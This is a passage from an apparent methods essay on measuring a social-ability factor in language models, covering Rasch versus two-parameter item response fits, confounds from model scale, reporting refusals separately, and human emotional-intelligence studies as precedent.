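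There is no single safe number of language models, but a common recommendation for the two-parameter model is at least 200. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), for example, used 15, and its two-parameter fit did not converge. The ability estimates ran from −15.9 to 11.1 on a scale where most values should lie within a few units of zero. The simpler Rasch model converged and ranked the language models exactly as their plain scores did.

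A social study with 40 models should therefore use the Rasch model or plain test scores, and look for the social dimension in correlations between whole tests. Several checks can show whether a more detailed fit is trustworthy:

- Calibrate the questions on two separate halves of the models and compare. Paquin and Jain got difficulties that correlated at 0.992 from two groups of 500, though related models in both groups would have helped.
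- Simulate answers from the fitted model, with the same number of language models, and see whether the procedure recovers the parameters.
- For methods that draw random samples of parameters, check that separate runs agree.
- Order the models and questions by success rate, and count how often the answers contradict that order, as *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) does.

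Social questions may fail the last check because they draw on a second ability, so failing it isn't a reason to discard them.

### Scale and refusals

All abilities rise together with scale, so the most useful models to test are those with similar general capability but different training.

Fitting a straight line to remove the effect of capability can also create a false correlation between social tests. If two social tests are easy, scores on them will rise quickly among weak models and flatten among strong ones. A straight line misses this bend in the same way for both tests, so their residuals will correlate even if neither measures anything social. Using harder questions avoids most of this problem, and so does converting percentages to a scale without a ceiling, such as the Rasch ability scale.

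A study should record whether a model attempts a task separately from how well it does. Five of the seven academic studies from which Dementaviciute and colleagues took their tests did not mention refusals. Scores that count refusals as zero show how a model behaves when people use it, while scores that exclude them show how well it does when it tries. A study should report both scores, along with how often each model attempts each task.

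Excluding refusals can leave too little data. In the MakeMePay test, no game had a usable score for all fifteen models once refused attempts were removed. A better design would base the main analysis on tasks that nearly every model accepts, such as settling a dispute between colleagues, and study manipulation separately, using only items that every model attempted.

### The precedent from people

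Later tests of people found a distinct factor where the 1936 comparison had not. MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014), in *Emotional Intelligence Is a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, gave 688 college students tests of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, with two measures of each. They also tested five conventional abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, with three measures of each. A model that fit the results well treated emotional intelligence as a distinct factor that loaded 0.80 on general intelligence. General intelligence therefore accounted for about 64% of the variation in emotional intelligence, leaving about 36% unexplained.

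MacCann and colleagues relied on one commercial set of emotion tests, so the factor could have come from those tests rather than from the ability. *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence* (Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren, 2019) repeated the analysis with different tests and 830 people. The emotion tests had an average correlation of 0.50 with one another and a correlation of 0.38 with the conventional tests, and the emotional factor loaded 0.70 on general intelligence. Bryan and Mayer (2021) combined 87 studies and also found that abilities concerned with people are distinct from those concerned with things.

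These results make a social dimension in language models worth looking for, and they suggest that one failure to find it with weak tests shouldn't rule it out. About 20 independent models would be enough to detect a loading of 0.80 if the social tests were as good as those in the first row of the sample-size table.

But the human result is only weak evidence of what a study of language models would find. People differ in social ability because of temperament, upbringing and experience, whereas language models differ because of what their developers trained them on and how. Social and technical skills could be more or less separate in models than in people, depending on what developers train for.

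Tests written for people may not measure the same thing in a model. Evans and colleagues measured how well people manage emotions by using 18 written situations, each with four possible responses, and scoring the answers by experts' ratings. A language model's training data may include such questions and their answers, and a model can choose the recommended response without being able to carry it through a conversation. A study that used only tests of this kind might find a factor for knowledge about emotions, so it should also include tests scored by the conversation's effect on the other person.
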